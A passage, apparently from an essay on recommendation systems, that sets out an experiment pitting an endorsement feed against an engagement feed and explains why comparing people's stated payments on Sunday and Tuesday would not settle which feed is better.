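| Endorsement feed | Engagement feed | The person is divided, and the dispute remains open |
| Engagement feed | Endorsement feed | The two feeds probably don't capture the difference they were built to capture |

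This experiment could refute either side's claim under the conditions that most favour that side. If tired people chose the endorsement feed for the next ten minutes, defenders of engagement ranking could no longer say that it gives people what they want in the moment. Its critics could no longer say that people would reject it on reflection if rested people who had used both feeds for some time chose the engagement feed for the week ahead.

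The research on snacks and films makes the divided result likely for at least some people. Comparing the payments they ask for would not settle which feed is better. Suppose a viewer wants $3 to give up the endorsement feed when asked on Sunday morning, and $1 to give up the engagement feed when asked on Tuesday night. The endorsement feed wins by $2 only if a dollar named on Sunday counts as much as a dollar named on Tuesday, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.
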